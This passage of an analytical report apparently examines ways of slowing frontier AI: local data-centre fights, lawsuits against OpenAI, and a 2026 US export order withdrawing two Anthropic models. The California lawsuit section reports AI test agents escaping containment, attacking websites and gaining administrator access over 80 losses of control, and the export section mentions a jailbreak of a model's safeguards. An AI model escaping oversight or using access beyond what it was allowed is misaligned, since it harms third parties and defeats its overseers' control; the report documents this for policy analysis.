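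The residents needed to persuade only a majority of a small board whose members depend on local votes. The board had the legal power to stop the project without Diode's agreement. The secrecy probably also helped the opposition, since even people with no view on data centres may resent a deal that their representatives cannot discuss.

However, the result was tiny for somebody who wants to slow frontier AI. Project Harper's cost was about 0.2% of the $770 billion that the largest data-centre owners were expected to spend in 2026. The residents were not trying to slow AI either, and they would have succeeded just as fully if Diode had built the same data centre in another state.

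Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centres, estimated that by March 2025 such opposition had blocked American projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. It counted another $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the second quarter of 2025. These figures are the announced values of whole projects. Some of the projects might have failed anyway, and the delayed ones may still open. Some places have also temporarily suspended all applications for data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after a developer withdrew a plan that residents had opposed.

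### When the data centre goes elsewhere

Local campaigns fail to slow AI mainly because the developer builds somewhere else. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since the developer needs only one town to agree, however many refuse.

Suppose that half of all towns would refuse a data centre and that each refusal delays the developer by six months. A developer who tries one town after another will be refused once on average before finding a willing town, for an average delay of six months. If the developer applies to five towns at once, the chance that all five refuse is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If 80% of towns would refuse, the average delay from trying them in turn rises to two years, and the chance that all five refuse rises to about 33%.

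A developer can therefore easily get round scattered refusals, though very widespread ones could begin to hinder it. The calculation also assumes that towns decide independently. Chesterton's campaign materials helped the residents of Peculiar, so one victory can make the next more likely, which would make the chance that every town refuses higher than calculated.

A data centre project can sometimes survive local opposition without moving. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large planned complex called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, switched to a cooling system that needs much less water, and continued under the county's rules. The vote partly addressed residents' worries about water, but it did nothing for people who wanted fewer AI chips.

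A statewide moratorium would be harder to escape than a town's, and a national one harder still, though a company could look abroad. Even a shortage of data centres might not slow the most dangerous work first, because a company short of compute can raise prices or limit its customers' use before it cuts the training of its next model. Opposition to data centres would slow frontier development only if it were broad enough to cause a shortage that those measures couldn't cover.

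### What helped in 43 disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues compared 43 disputes, including Reichstadter's hunger strike, the 2023 pause letter and the dispute in Peculiar. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results. They then added cases from earlier research and the news, and had 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or public body, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing new.

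Three researchers then traced each dispute through news reports, official statements and legal documents. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because one had found evidence another had missed, and settled them by discussion. They found that the targets of complaints tended to push back in six ways.

| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
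| Denying or playing down harm | An executive at an eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting ways to object | Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government prevents it from withdrawing services, which weakened a staff protest |
| Defending the system | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an algorithm that had lowered students' exam grades "robust" |
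| Keeping information secret | Non-disclosure agreements in Peculiar kept details of the data centre from residents |
| Conceding little or late | Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a tool that set Medicaid budgets, and had not finished by 2026 |

During the Maven revolt, Google kept information secret and played down the harm. Anthropic's treatment of Reichstadter fits none of the six, because Pi and colleagues found no report that the company had talked with him. Silence is a sensible choice for a company if its opponents cannot force it to answer.

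Five factors influenced the results. Challengers did better when they could show a concrete harm and who had caused it, when they had allies and publicity, and when the institution had an alternative and so could give way without losing much. It also helped if a court or regulator could enforce the result, and if the challengers framed their case to suit their aim, for instance as a breach of fair procedure or as part of a wider pattern. Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for the lack of another, so a large coalition cannot replace an enforceable rule.

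Four of the disputes ended within a year because most of these conditions were present. In one, an algorithm at Stanford's hospital left front-line doctors out of the first round of Covid vaccinations. The doctors protested, and within days the hospital apologised and let people decide instead of the algorithm. The harm was immediate, everybody knew whose algorithm it was, and the alternative was easy to adopt. The signatories of the pause letter had publicity and famous allies, but the harm they feared lay in the future and they were asking an industry to give up its commercial plans.

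Protesters outside AI companies face the same two obstacles. But the residents of Peculiar were also trying to prevent a future harm, and they won within a year. Campaigners in San Francisco also succeeded, persuading the city in 2019 to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. In both places the campaigners had to convince people who could pass a binding rule, which suggests that it matters much less that the harm hasn't happened yet when someone other than the company makes the decision.

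Sixteen of the 43 disputes (37%) ended at least partly with an institution abandoning a system or a plan. That percentage is not a reliable estimate of how often such campaigns succeed. Quiet failures rarely reach the news or an incident database, and Pi and colleagues drew some of their cases from earlier research into abandoned systems. They also chose cases for variety, so a common kind of failure might appear only once. They say their sample favours high-profile disputes. They found the five factors in these same cases, so someone would have to test the factors on new cases before using them to predict outcomes.

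Their categories also don't measure replacement. They record Maven as both a system that Google abandoned and an institutional reform, although the Pentagon kept the algorithms and the reform did not last.

### Whether public worry becomes policy

Polls give campaigners reason for hope. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI's development. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and neither survey question made people choose between restraining AI and other things they want from a government.

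Public concern has led to laws most easily when there were identifiable victims and the law didn't threaten any large company's main business. After AI-generated fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school in October 2023, victims and their families campaigned alongside public-interest groups. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against such images. A law to slow frontier AI would face far more powerful opponents, and so far there is no comparable group of victims to campaign for it.

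A law can also lose support after it passes. San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 for the facial-recognition ban in May 2019, after a coalition of 26 organisations campaigned for it. In March 2024 the city's voters approved Proposition E, which lets the police adopt new surveillance tools and ask for approval up to a year later. Campaigners who want to restrain AI for decades would have to keep winning votes like the one on Proposition E.

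Elections can also come too late to affect a decision. In November 2025 voters in Georgia replaced two of the five members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity companies, after a campaign dominated by rising bills and the demands of data centres. In December, before the winners took office, the old commission unanimously approved about 10 gigawatts of new electricity supply, most of it for data centres.

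## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and what courts can order

The aldermen of the town of Peculiar could keep out a data centre because their voters disliked it. A judge can bind a company just as firmly, but to get a court to halt an AI company's work, a plaintiff has to show that the company is breaking the law. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, is trying to show that about OpenAI.

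### What Bonta alleges

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance lets the state act against something that harms or endangers a whole community.

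Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and deliberately left out protections that it builds into its released models. Meanwhile, OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. He says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

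Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and says the break-in was the foreseeable result of a company putting speed before safety. That makes the case fairly ordinary, because a judge would only have to decide whether OpenAI took the precautions it had described, without taking a view on superintelligence. These precautions included the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities.

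Bonta wants an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), an end to the alleged nuisance, the surrender of improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The total penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. Together, the two defendants would owe $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counts once, $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the July attack counts, and $5 billion if the judge counts a misleading statement to each of a million customers.

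The case has barely begun, and OpenAI's formal answer is not due until mid-December at the earliest, because defendants in California have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond. Bonta writes that AI has great potential if companies develop it safely, so the injunction he wants seems more likely to change how OpenAI contains and monitors its models than to end their development.

### What a judge needs before ordering a halt

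Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for a much broader order, which would stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. One of the four is the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which shares its name with the organiser of October's walkout. Both cases rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but the nonprofits face a harder task at almost every step.

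The nonprofits must establish standing, the legal right to bring the case. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, but the attorney general can sue for the public without such a loss. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna, so theirs may be enough.

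The plaintiff must also show a recognised legal wrong, and building something dangerous is not automatically illegal. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits name five practices they consider unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. No American legislature has banned either, so a judge would have to find that general business and nuisance laws already prohibit them. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime, but usually only if somebody does it knowingly, and OpenAI could argue that nobody knowingly did so. Bonta can avoid much of this problem by showing that the company misled people about its precautions.

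Harm is the hardest requirement to meet in a case about a feared catastrophe. A plaintiff who wants an order before trial generally has to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot put right. Human extinction would be irreparable, but federal courts also require the harm to be likely. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the US Navy's use of sonar, which lower courts had imposed to protect whales, and held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough.

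In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits' lawyers use the executives' own warnings as evidence, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If he is right and the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of disaster during a two-year wait for trial is 1 − 0.75^0.2, or about 6%. Someone comparing harms and benefits might think this risk justifies almost any delay, but few judges would call a 6% chance likely. California's state judges have more discretion than federal ones because they weigh the harm on each side together with the strength of the case. A very grave harm can partly make up for a weaker case, though the plaintiff still needs some prospect of winning.

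A judge can examine a past incident by reading the logs and questioning the people who were on call. But an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and OpenAI will presumably say that it has fixed the faults. More than 80 losses of control would be good evidence that the problem recurs. Bonta also benefits from a legal presumption. When the state is likely to win a case enforcing a law that provides for injunctions, California judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant unless the defendant shows otherwise.

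Finally, the judge has to be able to tell whether the company is obeying. This was easy in an April 2026 case, in which a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes her lawyers' argument that OpenAI had restored his account after its own systems flagged him as dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that four days after she sued, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account locked and hand over his chat logs. The plaintiff could point to one identifiable danger, and OpenAI had already suspended the account, so obeying took almost no effort.

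An order to keep test agents off the internet would be harder to supervise, though an inspector could check compliance. An order to stop developing frontier AI would need definitions that no statute provides. For example, the judge would have to decide whether the order covers retraining an old model, or research into better methods not yet used in a large training run. A limit on compute might work, but the judge would have to choose the number.

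In California, an appeal generally suspends a court order to do something new but not an order to stop doing something. If a judge ordered OpenAI to build better safeguards, the company might be able to delay complying by appealing, while a ban on certain tests could take effect at once.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the break-in. His case was mainly about ChatGPT as a product. He accused the company of hiding ChatGPT's risks and endangering children, and his ten counts included deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press, *Another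 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

If these states win on the product claims alone, OpenAI can comply by changing its advertising and its chatbot, and can keep training larger models. But on 28 September Uthmeier asked for more in his existing case, requesting a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported that he also wanted the chatbot to stop using first-person language and to stop prolonging conversations. His lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" by publicly endorsing restraint.

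That is clever but not quite right, because the executives had asked for rules that would bind their competitors too, and Uthmeier's order would bind only OpenAI. The order would also let a county judge in Florida decide how a California company does its research, which OpenAI would probably contest.

The request was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. The September request cannot have caused the pause, which OpenAI announced on 25 September, three days before the request, and ended on 1 October. The June lawsuit and Bonta's investigation may have added to the pressure, but agents had also just escaped from another test environment, and that alone is enough to explain a six-day pause.

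### Challenges to OpenAI's change of form

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. He asked a federal judge to block its plan to become a more conventional business. On 4 March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, finding that he had not shown he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial.

Policing charities is mainly the job of state attorneys general, and Musk had also named Bonta in the case. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). He and Kathleen Jennings, his counterpart in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, were already reviewing the plan. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025 on terms it had agreed with them. Musk's case went to trial the following spring but has not undone the change. Bonta's lawsuit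 in November named the foundation and company that the change had created.

Bonta and Jennings got more than Musk because OpenAI needed their consent. Like the aldermen of Peculiar, they could withhold it without proving a legal wrong or likely harm. Under the terms of their consent, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. An internal committee reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and can stop its release.

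The break-in happened nine months later. The committee's power to block a release did not help, because the agents were running on unreleased experimental models. The conditions were a real gain for outsiders, but they were strongest when OpenAI was about to release a model, and by July 2026 a model could do damage before its release.

### Months in court, weeks between models

GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after about ten weeks. Few court proceedings move that fast.

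| Proceeding | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| Order to keep one ChatGPT account locked | 4 days |
| Musk's request for an early injunction, until the refusal | About 3 months |
| Florida's suit, until a judge settled which court would hear it | About 3 months |
| Musk's federal suit, from filing to trial | About 21 months |
| California's nuisance case over lead paint, from filing to settlement | 19 years |

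Florida and OpenAI spent three months on the preliminary question of whether the state's lawsuit belonged in state or federal court. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which Florida called an attempt to delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). A federal judge sent it back, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September, and by then GPT-6 Astra had come out.

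The lead-paint case is an extreme one. California's courts aim to finish 75% of large civil cases within a year and all within two, though they allow about three years for exceptionally complex ones. Many cases end early because the parties settle. If Bonta's case takes two years and OpenAI keeps releasing a model every ten weeks, it will release about ten more before judgment, though some may be only small improvements.

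A slow case is still useful, because even a late order would bind OpenAI's future models. It is least useful to people who expect superintelligence within a couple of years. They would need an injunction before trial, when it is hardest to show that harm is likely.

Even a quick injunction against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google, which could take its place. The nonprofits tried to solve this by suing five companies together. A court order would also avoid the antitrust risk of a voluntary agreement. But a judge has to find that each defendant broke the law. The four smaller incidents in the nonprofits' opening paragraph all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so the case against the other three companies looks weaker. A California judge also has no practical way to restrain a competitor in China.

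### Disclosure, damages and settlements

Lawsuits and investigations can force companies to reveal information long before a verdict. The public knows about the 80 losses of control because OpenAI had to answer Bonta's questions. He still complains that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A judge could order it to produce more. In August, fifteen attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, told OpenAI to keep everything connected with the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Musk's trial also made internal evidence public. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes how a coalition of more than 50 organisations used that evidence to press Bonta to reopen his 2025 agreement.

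Holding a company liable for breaking its own published safety policy could backfire, because its lawyers would then want a vaguer policy and fewer candid emails. California's SB 53 reduces this risk a little by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Damages and penalties make carelessness more expensive. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and state officials say the total could reach billions, according to Fox Business' *Florida AG says OpenAI 'exposed' to billions in potential damages*. Sums that large could lead a company to spend more on containing its agents. They are a poor deterrent against the worst outcomes, though, because no company can pay more than it owns. Insurance may not cover the rest. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

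A settlement is probably the most useful outcome Bonta can hope for soon. OpenAI could agree to outside inspectors, prompt reports of every escape and a halt to testing whenever monitoring fails. A judge could enforce those promises without first deciding whether the company broke the law. OpenAI would be unlikely to agree to stop training new models while its competitors continued.

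## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two models, the federal government sent the company a letter that led it to withdraw both from every customer in the world within hours. The government did not need a judge to do this, whereas California's lawsuit against OpenAI may take two years to reach a judgment.

### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

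In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed officials. The White House drafted an executive order in response, but President Trump cancelled the signing ceremony in May, a few hours before it was due to begin. Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called to object. Critics of the draft feared that it would slow American companies and that a voluntary review of new models could become a licensing system.

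Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a framework in which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them, down from 90 days in the draft. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A disclaimer rules out using the framework to create any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

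Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was available to the general public, with strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer protections and was available only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then reported a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withhold the models, and it refused.

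At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to notify a single company that it needs an export licence for a named item, and they take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. That night Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

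On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

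### How an export rule emptied the domestic market

Under American export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick's letter applied this rule to the use of a chatbot. On this reading, a German student in Boston who asked Fable a question was receiving an export to Germany, even though the model never left Anthropic's servers.

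Americans could still lawfully use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign, a check that wrongly admitted one foreign user in 1,000 would still have let in 100,000 people without a licence. Mills reported that breaches carried financial and civil penalties. Turning the models off for everybody was the only safe way to comply that evening.

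Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used export law to get a complete withdrawal that no statute let them order directly. That seems likely, since they had already asked Anthropic to withhold the models from everyone.

### What stopped, and what didn't

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9–12 June | Open to the public | A small group of partners |
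| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | Open to the public again | Approved American organisations, with talks about adding others |

The controls lasted 18 days and applied only to these two models, so customers could still use Anthropic's older ones. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to train new models, and the company did not mention a halt to research or training in either of its public statements about the order. In those weeks it trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable. Anthropic's *Newsroom* listed the launch of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, beside the news of Fable's return.

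The letter may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly, because it also covered the company's foreign employees. The think tank CFR pointed out that some of the people who built and maintain the models are foreign nationals. They had no exemption for Mythos 5 until 26 June. Suppose the new model made research 6% faster and the whole research staff had to go back to the old one for those 14 days. By the formula used for Anthropic's six-week training delay, they would have lost 14 × (1 − 1/1.06) days of progress, or about 0.8 of a day. The real loss was probably smaller, since the letter did not restrict American staff.

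Rivals had little time to take Anthropic's place, and the government held back the most likely one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July. The executive could slow the leader and its closest competitor in the same month, which gave it an advantage over a court with a single defendant. It had no such power over Chinese developers. Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's test.

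### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm called it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on that regulation, because the requirement applied to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

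The bigger dispute is over what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. A model's weights are plausibly technology, and giving them to a foreign engineer is plausibly a release. But a customer never sees the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

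The government could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that access may gradually give away the technology, because foreign companies can train their own models on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. Second, the government could argue that some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

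In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework at least plausible but far from clear on whether remote use is an export. Even if it isn't, the department could keep foreign employees from accessing a model's weights. That could slow research more than the June shutdown did, but it might also drive those researchers to projects in other countries.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little reason for a court to rule on the order.

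### Review, secrecy and motive

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the letter and that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said is-informed letters need no such approval (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks and, when asked who had done it, pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and repaired versions of Fable's safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the evaluation.

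Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Is-informed letters are normally confidential, and the public could read this one only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The government argued that Anthropic was selling a dangerous product and refused to withdraw it. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". An official told Mills that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5,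 could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge, because the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel the company. According to CFR, some people said instead that the government acted because Anthropic had shared a powerful version of Mythos with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

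The quick settlement is some evidence that the government wasn't trying to destroy Anthropic. So is the request to OpenAI, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking ability in general. But the government could have had a real security concern and still treated a company it disliked more harshly. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. The public still can't tell whether the original fault justified withdrawing the models.

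### What "voluntary" meant afterwards

After June, developers had good reason to treat the voluntary framework as compulsory. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the executive order. Sam Altman had welcomed the order when Trump signed it, but when OpenAI had to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, he called the restriction "bad news".

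Tillipman describes how federal contracts could make the framework binding without a new law. An agency buying AI could first give higher ratings to bidders that had been through the government's tests, and later refuse bids from those that hadn't. Contractors could then require the same of the companies that supply their models. A developer that failed the classified tests would have no clear way to challenge the result.

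The government finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. It objects that a president can now decide in secret which models are released and who gets them first. He could give only one political party early access before an election, or hold back a model when his family has invested in a competitor.

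Many supporters of licensing disliked this version. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that independent testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Transformer's writer thought truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the June system arbitrary and complained that officials had acted only after customers were using the model.

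### What the law would require of a regular approval system

A government that wanted to approve every frontier model would need Congress to authorize it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it claims power over matters of great economic or political importance. An article in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any permit system without plausible backing in a statute. Lutnick avoided a direct test of the doctrine by writing to one company under an existing law.

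Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, studied how a proper regulatory system could survive court challenges based on free speech, administrative law and due process. They think Congress could require approval before a company trains a model, releases its weights or sells access to it, much as the Food and Drug Administration controls each stage of a new drug.

In the 1990s, a researcher, Daniel Bernstein, challenged on free-speech grounds a rule that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program, and a federal court agreed that his source code was speech. The decision binds no other court, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. Mark and Scher expect the constitution to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, which are instructions for a machine. A licensing system for models would probably survive a legal challenge if it had fair procedures.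 A system for keeping AI research secret would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

Administrative law makes regulation slow. Federal agencies usually have to propose a rule, take public comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. By then, the models it describes may be out of date. Mark and Scher consider this the largest obstacle to approving models. Congress could allow a faster procedure, but a company would have stronger grounds to complain that nobody had heard its side.

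Such a complaint would be based on the constitutional right to due process. If a company has a legal right to develop or sell a model, the government must give it fair notice and a hearing before taking that right away. Mark and Scher consider this a negligible problem for an approval system, but they advise lawmakers to define exactly what a company is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

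A statute could cover training, which would be a large advantage for people who want to slow frontier AI development. Export controls apply when technology passes to someone else, so they would not cover a company that trained a model in the United States, let only American employees use it and never released it. A rule about customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because it involved unreleased models.

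### The Pentagon punishes restraint

Four months before the Commerce Department penalised Anthropic for being too ready to release a model, the Pentagon had penalised it for being too cautious. Anthropic had dropped most of its limits on military use but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to allow all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

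Amodei refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal designation under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and broken the statute it relied on. Invoking national security, she wrote, was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after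 taking two of the three actions it was meant to support. They had first argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude once the military was using it, but by the time of the ruling neither side disputed that the company had no such access. Lin also thought it odd for the government to call a company a saboteur while still negotiating a contract with it.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the military considered necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two courts disagreed about the risk from Anthropic as well as the wording of two statutes, since Lin saw no evidence that the company would sabotage its model.

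Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, but did not let it force those contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. In October the company asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its argument that the decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

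### Who gets to aim the power

The June order shows that a government can act as quickly as the AI industry. It got a model withdrawn three days after release, while most lawsuits take months or years. People who want a frontier AI project stopped in an emergency will therefore probably turn to the executive branch, as "Pacing the Frontier" did when it appealed to Washington in July.

Amazon came closest to being a successful petitioner in this case. The Wall Street Journal reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the company's concerns to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. Few campaigners could do the same, and even Amazon did not control the result. It had found a fault in Fable's safeguards, but the government's response also cut off Mythos, and Amazon's own cloud customers lost access to Fable.

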